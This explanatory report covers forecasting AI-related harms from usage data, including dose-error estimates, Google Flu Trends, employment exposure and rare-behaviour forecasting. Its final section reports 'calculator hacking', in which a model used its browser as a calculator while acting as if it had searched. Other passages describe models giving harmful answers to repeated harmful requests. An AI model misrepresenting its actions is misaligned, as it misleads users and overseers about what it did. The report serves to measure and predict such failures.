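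The estimate also depends on which outcome is measured. After the launch, OpenAI might detect fewer messages about suicide because users feel better, or because they hide their plans from a chatbot that could alert their mother. Data on hospital admissions would help distinguish between these explanations. The estimate could also be wrong if the company launches the feature first where it expects it to work best, or updates its model at the same time. Even a perfect comparison would measure the effect of this feature, not the effect of using ChatGPT.

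#### Linking records with consent

Researchers have to link individual records to find out whether people who use a chatbot in a certain way later come to harm. With users' permission, a company could send a statistical agency a few counts, such as each person's weekly hours of use and number of conversations about self-harm. The health service would send the agency records of the same people's hospital visits. The agency would match the records, remove the names and let researchers analyse them on its computers.

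People in the worst difficulties may be the least likely to agree, and those who have died can't be asked, so the study has to recruit people before any harm occurs. Matching errors would make any link look weaker. The study would also need many volunteers, because if 100,000 people agreed and resembled OpenAI's users, only about 150 would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week.

The most serious source of error is that a crisis can cause both heavy use and a hospital visit. Researchers can compare each person's weeks of heavy use with their other weeks, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as age or a chronic illness, but not of a divorce that happened in the same week. Randomization would help. For example, the company could offer a limit on late-night use to a randomly chosen group of the volunteers, and researchers could then follow all the volunteers' records.

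### Working through an example: wrong doses of medicine

Suppose the health regulator that asked about medicine doses now wants to estimate how many days people spend in hospital each year because one company's chatbot told them the wrong dose. All the figures below are invented.

The company's classifier flags 130,000 dose conversations a month among users of all ages. Reviewers confirm 900 of the 1,000 they check, so about 117,000 are actually dose conversations. They also find 10 missed dose conversations among 1,000 other health conversations. To scale this up, the regulator needs the total number of other health conversations, which it should also have requested in its letter. If there are a million, the classifier missed about 10,000 dose conversations. The corrected total is 127,000 a month, or about 1.5 million a year if other months are similar.

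| Term | Source | Best estimate | Could be too high or low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose conversations a year | Usage data, corrected by reviewers | 1.5 million | 1.1 |
| Share with a wrong dose | The regulator's own tests | 1% | 2 |
| Extra chance that a wrong dose puts someone in hospital | Expert judgement | 1% | 10 |
| Days in hospital per case | Hospital records | 2 | 1.5 |

The best estimates give 15,000 wrong answers, 150 hospital cases and 300 days in hospital a year. Multiplying all the lowest values and then all the highest would give a range from 9 to 9,900 days, but all four estimates are unlikely to be that wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the regulator can combine the factors by taking their logarithms, adding the squares and taking the square root:

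√((ln 1.1)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 10)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 2.44

Since e^2.44 is about 11.5, the range is roughly 26 to 3,400 days.

The extra chance that a wrong dose puts someone in hospital is by far the largest source of uncertainty. It depends on how many people follow the advice, how dangerous the dose is, and what they would have taken otherwise. Perfect usage data would barely change the range, but if a study of linked records reduced this uncertainty from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2, the range would shrink to about 100 to 870 days.

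The calculation also counts only wrong answers. About 1.5 million conversations a year contain a correct dose, and some of those users would otherwise have guessed. If one in 10,000 of these conversations prevents a guess bad enough to require hospital treatment, the chatbot prevents about 150 cases a year, which is also the best estimate of how many it causes. The regulator therefore can't yet tell whether stopping chatbots from giving doses would reduce poisonings or increase them. It could start by having poison centres ask every caller where they got the dose, which would cost little and could soon show whether the estimate of 150 cases a year is plausible.

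## Forecasting risks from usage trends

A rule on medicine doses could take two years to come into force, so the regulator also needs to know how its estimate of 150 hospital cases a year might change. Usage data can help estimate current cases as well as future ones. If hospitals publish poisoning figures six months late but a chatbot company can count dose conversations within days, a model that links the two could estimate this month's poisonings, a method economists call nowcasting.

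Projecting a trend requires more assumptions. If dose conversations doubled over the past two years, the regulator might assume that they will double again, from 1.5 million a year to 3 million. To forecast harm, it also has to state how accurate it expects the chatbots to be. If they stay as accurate as today, 3 million conversations would lead to about 300 hospital cases. If a new model cuts the share of wrong doses from 1% to 0.4%, there would be about 120 cases, fewer than today even though use would have doubled.

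### Why growth curves mislead

New technologies often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. Forecasters commonly describe this with an S-shaped logistic curve:

adoption in year t = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the ceiling, the share of people who will ever adopt the technology, while a and b set when and how fast adoption rises. Suppose surveys find that 10%, 18% and 29% of workers use AI agents in three successive years. The table shows two curves fitted to these figures, one with a ceiling of 50% and the other 90%.

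| Year | Survey | Curve with a 50% ceiling | Curve with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.9% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 18% | 18.3% | 17.8% |
| 3 | 29% | 28.8% | 29.2% |
| 4 | | 38% | 43% |
| 5 | | 44% | 58% |
| 6 | | 47% | 70% |

Both curves pass within 0.4 percentage points of every survey result, which is less than the sampling error of most surveys. They nearly agree about the following year, but three years out they differ by 23 points. The early data contain almost no information about the ceiling, K, so the forecaster's choice of K in effect determines the long-term forecast. It is more honest to publish both curves and state which year 4 result would favour each one. A survey of 2,000 workers has a margin of error of about two points, which is small enough to distinguish 38% from 43%.

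#### What breaks a series

Even a well-chosen curve can give a wrong forecast if the figures stop measuring the same thing. Yin and Ogut point out that the five releases of Anthropic's usage data between December 2024 and February 2026 span five versions of Claude, the launch of Claude Code and at least two price changes. An occupation's share of conversations could rise because its work is changing, or because a cheaper plan attracted different customers.

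Large developers' usage figures could also flatten while total use keeps growing, if users switch to open-source models. Fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI were using such models in March 2026, but Carollo and colleagues note that the models have recently gained a lot of market share on OpenRouter and similar platforms. Customers on those platforms are sophisticated, heavy users, so this may be an early sign of a broader shift.

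The easiest break in a trend to repair is one caused by a change of categories. Suppose a company widens its definition of "health" in January to include fitness, and the share of health conversations rises from 8% in December to 10%. If the company also applies the new definition to December's conversations and gets 9.6%, only 0.4 points of the rise reflect a change in usage. A data-sharing agreement should require companies to apply both definitions to the same period and to provide a dated list of launches, price changes and classifier updates.

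### Google Flu Trends

The best-known attempt to estimate current conditions from usage data was very accurate at first but later became very inaccurate. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from doctors on the share of visits that involve flu-like illness, and publishes the figures one to two weeks late. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) tried to avoid that delay by estimating the share from Google searches.

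They took the 50 million most common American search queries from 2003 to 2008 and calculated each query's share of all searches, week by week. Software then tested every query separately to see how well it matched the CDC's figures in nine regions. The best results came from adding up the 45 highest-scoring queries, most of which concerned flu symptoms, complications and remedies. The final model was a single equation:

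logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The logit of a share x is ln(x ÷ (1 − x)).

Ginsberg and colleagues tested the model on 42 weeks of data they had not used to build it. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. During the 2007–2008 season, the model detected a sharp rise in flu-like illness in the mid-Atlantic states in early February and a peak in early March, and the CDC's data later confirmed both. The researchers warned that worried but healthy people might run the same searches as sick people, and said the system was not meant to replace reports from doctors.

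#### The errors

The model first failed in 2009, when it missed the first wave of the H1N1 swine flu pandemic in the United States. Google updated it that September with data from the start of the pandemic (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*), and the updated version tracked the second wave better.

The updated model's estimates were then too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. At one point in the 2012–2013 season, its estimate was more than double the CDC's. It also put that season's peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. A simple projection of the CDC's own figures, even from data three weeks old, would have been more accurate.

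#### What went wrong

One cause was that Google's team searched 50 million queries for ones that matched only 1,152 data points. If each unrelated query had a one-in-a-million chance of fitting by accident, about 50 would fit. Queries about high school basketball scored well because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. The team left out the unrelated queries it recognised, but the original model still seems to have detected winter as well as flu. That would help explain why it missed a pandemic that began in spring.

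Alarming news coverage probably contributed to the errors of 2012–2013, but it can't explain two years of overestimates. Google's changes to its search engine are a more likely cause. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, including flu treatments to people who had searched for flu. In 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever. Both changes could increase flu searches even if the number of flu cases stayed the same. Outsiders could not check this properly because Google never published the 45 queries.

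Chatbot usage data can have the same problem. If a company changes its chatbot to ask unhappy users whether they have thought about suicide, more conversations will mention suicide, and a model built on earlier data will falsely indicate a crisis.

#### The repairs

One week's error in Google's estimates helped to predict the next week's, so the errors could be corrected. Researchers combined Google's estimates with older CDC data and continually adjusted for recent errors. The combination's average error was less than half that of Google's estimates alone, and about a quarter smaller than that of a projection from CDC data alone. The search data was therefore useful, but only as a supplement. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* used Google's estimates this way, to fill in the last few weeks, for which the CDC had no final figures.

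Google stopped publishing its Flu Trends estimates in 2015. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that their bad reputation is "probably misplaced", partly because the most cited study of the errors followed an unusually bad season. This argument is fair for the average season, but health agencies need the estimates most in unusual seasons.

### Exposure to AI and employment

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs used to rely on what AI could do in theory. In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which also accounts for how people use Claude. A task counts only if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. Suppose workers in some occupation spend 40% of their time on a task that people fully automate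 with Claude, 30% on one that Claude assists with, and 30% on one that never appears in the usage data. The occupation's exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 55%.

Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Computer and mathematical occupations as a group had an observed exposure of 33%, compared with 94% on the theoretical measure. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had an observed exposure of zero.

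Anthropic then compared the scores with official projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in exposure, but it showed no such relationship with the theoretical measure alone. This is the clearest sign so far that usage data add information beyond the theoretical measure, but the evidence is weak. The projections are themselves forecasts, and Anthropic notes that past official projections for occupations did little better than extending existing trends in a straight line. Yin and Ogut also found that weighting the data to match the American workforce shrank the relationship by 45%, though their method may overcorrect.

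#### Young workers

Actual unemployment showed no significant effect of AI. The gap in unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no exposure had barely changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Anthropic estimated that its method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so the method would pick up a severe recession among office workers but could miss a mild one.

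AI may have affected hiring. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. Some may have taken other jobs or gone back to university instead.

Payroll records show a similar pattern more clearly. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data on millions of workers from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, this gap was 15%. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

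The researchers used Anthropic's usage data to separate occupations in which AI mostly automates tasks from those in which it mostly assists people. The declines occurred mainly in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising. Higher interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously produce that difference.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as patterns, without claiming that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

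#### Contrary evidence from Denmark

Exposure describes an occupation, so it can't show whether a particular employer uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* because they linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. All the workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as software development and customer support. The paper rules out average effects on earnings and hours of more than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release.

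They also found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut back on young workers more than other workplaces had. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline. It isn't conclusive, because AI can also eliminate jobs at firms that don't use it. For example, a translation agency might stop hiring because its clients now use ChatGPT. The records also end in December 2024, before AI agents became common. Carollo and colleagues at the US central bank see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the transition is still to come.

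Together, the studies suggest that usage data help identify which occupations to watch. Nobody has yet shown that the data predict employment, since all these comparisons were made after the fact. A fair test would be to record each occupation's exposure score today, use it to predict employment a year from now, and check whether the predictions are more accurate than those based only on past trends and theoretical exposure.

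### Forecasting rare behaviour by AI models

A failure too rare to appear in testing can become almost certain once millions of people use a model. Suppose each request of a certain kind has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions. The chance of at least one failure is 63% in 100,000 requests and 95% in 300,000. A forecast of such a failure therefore depends on how many requests of that kind people send, which usage data can show.

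Requests also vary greatly in risk, and the riskiest few can account for most of the danger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict how bad the worst request in a large deployment will be. The first step is to measure each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, for example by sending the request many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. This measurement distinguishes a request that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts from a harmless one, which an ordinary test does not.

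Jones and colleagues then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions. They assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for a transformed version of the probabilities. Under this assumption, −log p, where p is the worst request's elicitation probability, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

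For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 requests, where the riskiest succeeds about once in 180 attempts, and about 1.69 for 100,000, where it succeeds about once in 49. The actual method fits a line to the ten riskiest test requests, so one unusual request can still change the forecast considerably.

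#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across a wider range of tests. The average error in the wider tests was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

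Accuracy within a factor of ten is enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand, but not to set a precise safety limit. The test also favoured the method. A language model wrote all the requests, and the small and large samples came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when they discover what works.

Later research has mostly reduced the work needed to make these measurements. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that one version of Meta's Llama model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once. When asked each one 10,000 times, it gave a harmful answer at least once to 74% of them. To avoid asking so many times, they alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the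 copy gives a certain harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each such answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change its risk by several orders of magnitude.

Their method requires access to the model's inner workings. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) instead spends more attempts on the harder problems. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) looks at unfinished answers and concentrates on those that seem likely to end in failure.

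### Making a forecast usable

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2025 that AI could raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In July 2026, the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he did not think AI would make unemployment "noticeably higher" within a year. Both could turn out to be right, since Amodei's period runs until 2030, although *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents them as being in sharp tension. Both would also be hard to prove wrong, because "could" is compatible with almost any outcome, "noticeably" has no number attached, and people will disagree about how much of any change in unemployment AI caused.

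A usable forecast starts with a question that will have a clear answer. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the payroll figures on a public dashboard, so a labour ministry might ask, "Will the employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 be at least 23% in June 2027, according to the first figure published for that month?" The ministry should also specify what happens if the researchers change their method, for example that a named statistician will decide the answer. The question does not cover whether AI is causing the gap, because that needs a separate study.

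Before the forecaster gives a probability, the ministry decides how high it would have to be for the ministry to act. Suppose it could prepare a training programme now for £10 million, and that this would save £40 million if the gap widened that far. Preparing is worthwhile on average if the probability is above 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, so the ministry should start if the forecast is, say, 40%.

#### Trigger values

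A ministry can also tie its response to a measured value. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a similar framework, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026). The framework recommends government responses for three levels of disruption by AI: unemployment of 5%, 10%, and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. Unemployment was 4.3% at the time.

The 5% trigger is clear, but an ordinary recession could set it off, and unemployment tends to rise after employers have already stopped hiring. The third level can't work as a trigger until it has a number. A trigger based on usage data could give an earlier warning. For example, it could be set off if the share of customer service conversations that AI handles without a person doubles within six months. Such a trigger would be easier to set off by mistake, so the ministry might use it to start an investigation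 and wait for employment data before spending much money.

Before the figures arrive, decision-makers should agree on the level that would trigger action. Otherwise, those who oppose acting can always say that the latest figure isn't high enough.

#### Scoring

Once the answer is known, the ministry can calculate a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. If the gap reaches 24%, the 40% forecast scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If it stays at 20%, the forecast scores (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

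A forecaster can get one good score by luck, so the ministry should average dozens of scores. It should also compare that average with the average score of a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change. If the ministry's own response might have prevented the forecast event, it should score that forecast separately.

The Brier score is a poor choice for forecasts of rare disasters. If no disaster happens, forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 both score almost zero, though one is a hundred times the other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that depends on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. A safety regulator would probably want the heavier penalty, since underestimating the risk of a disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it.

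### The record so far

The best public record of forecasts based on AI usage data comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and used a classifier to count the failures. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

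For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the results, although they had changed the method after the model's release. Across the releases, when the rate of one kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of disallowed content that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests.

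Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as its predecessor. It was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially. As with flu, the more elaborate method was most useful when rates changed, and recent figures were hard to beat when they changed little.

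The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools responded, rather than to changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Forecasting may be harder when a new model can do things the old one couldn't, because nobody will have asked the old one to do them.

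Outsiders can make similar forecasts with public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat conversations that were two to three years old, yet their forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates of misbehaviour on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, which rarely appear in WildChat.

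These forecasts are about what a model does, not what happens to people afterwards. There seems to be no comparable public record of scored forecasts that used AI usage data to predict job losses, fraud or self-harm. McCrory's forecast gave no probability, and the year it covers ends in July 2027.

Forecasters could start building such a record with existing data. OpenAI's Signals series has 27 months of figures, so they could fit their methods to the first 15 months and check how well those methods predict the other 12. This would test only forecasts of usage, and forecasters who have already seen the later figures might unconsciously favour methods that fit them. Publishing predictions for next year's figures now would avoid that bias and take little effort.
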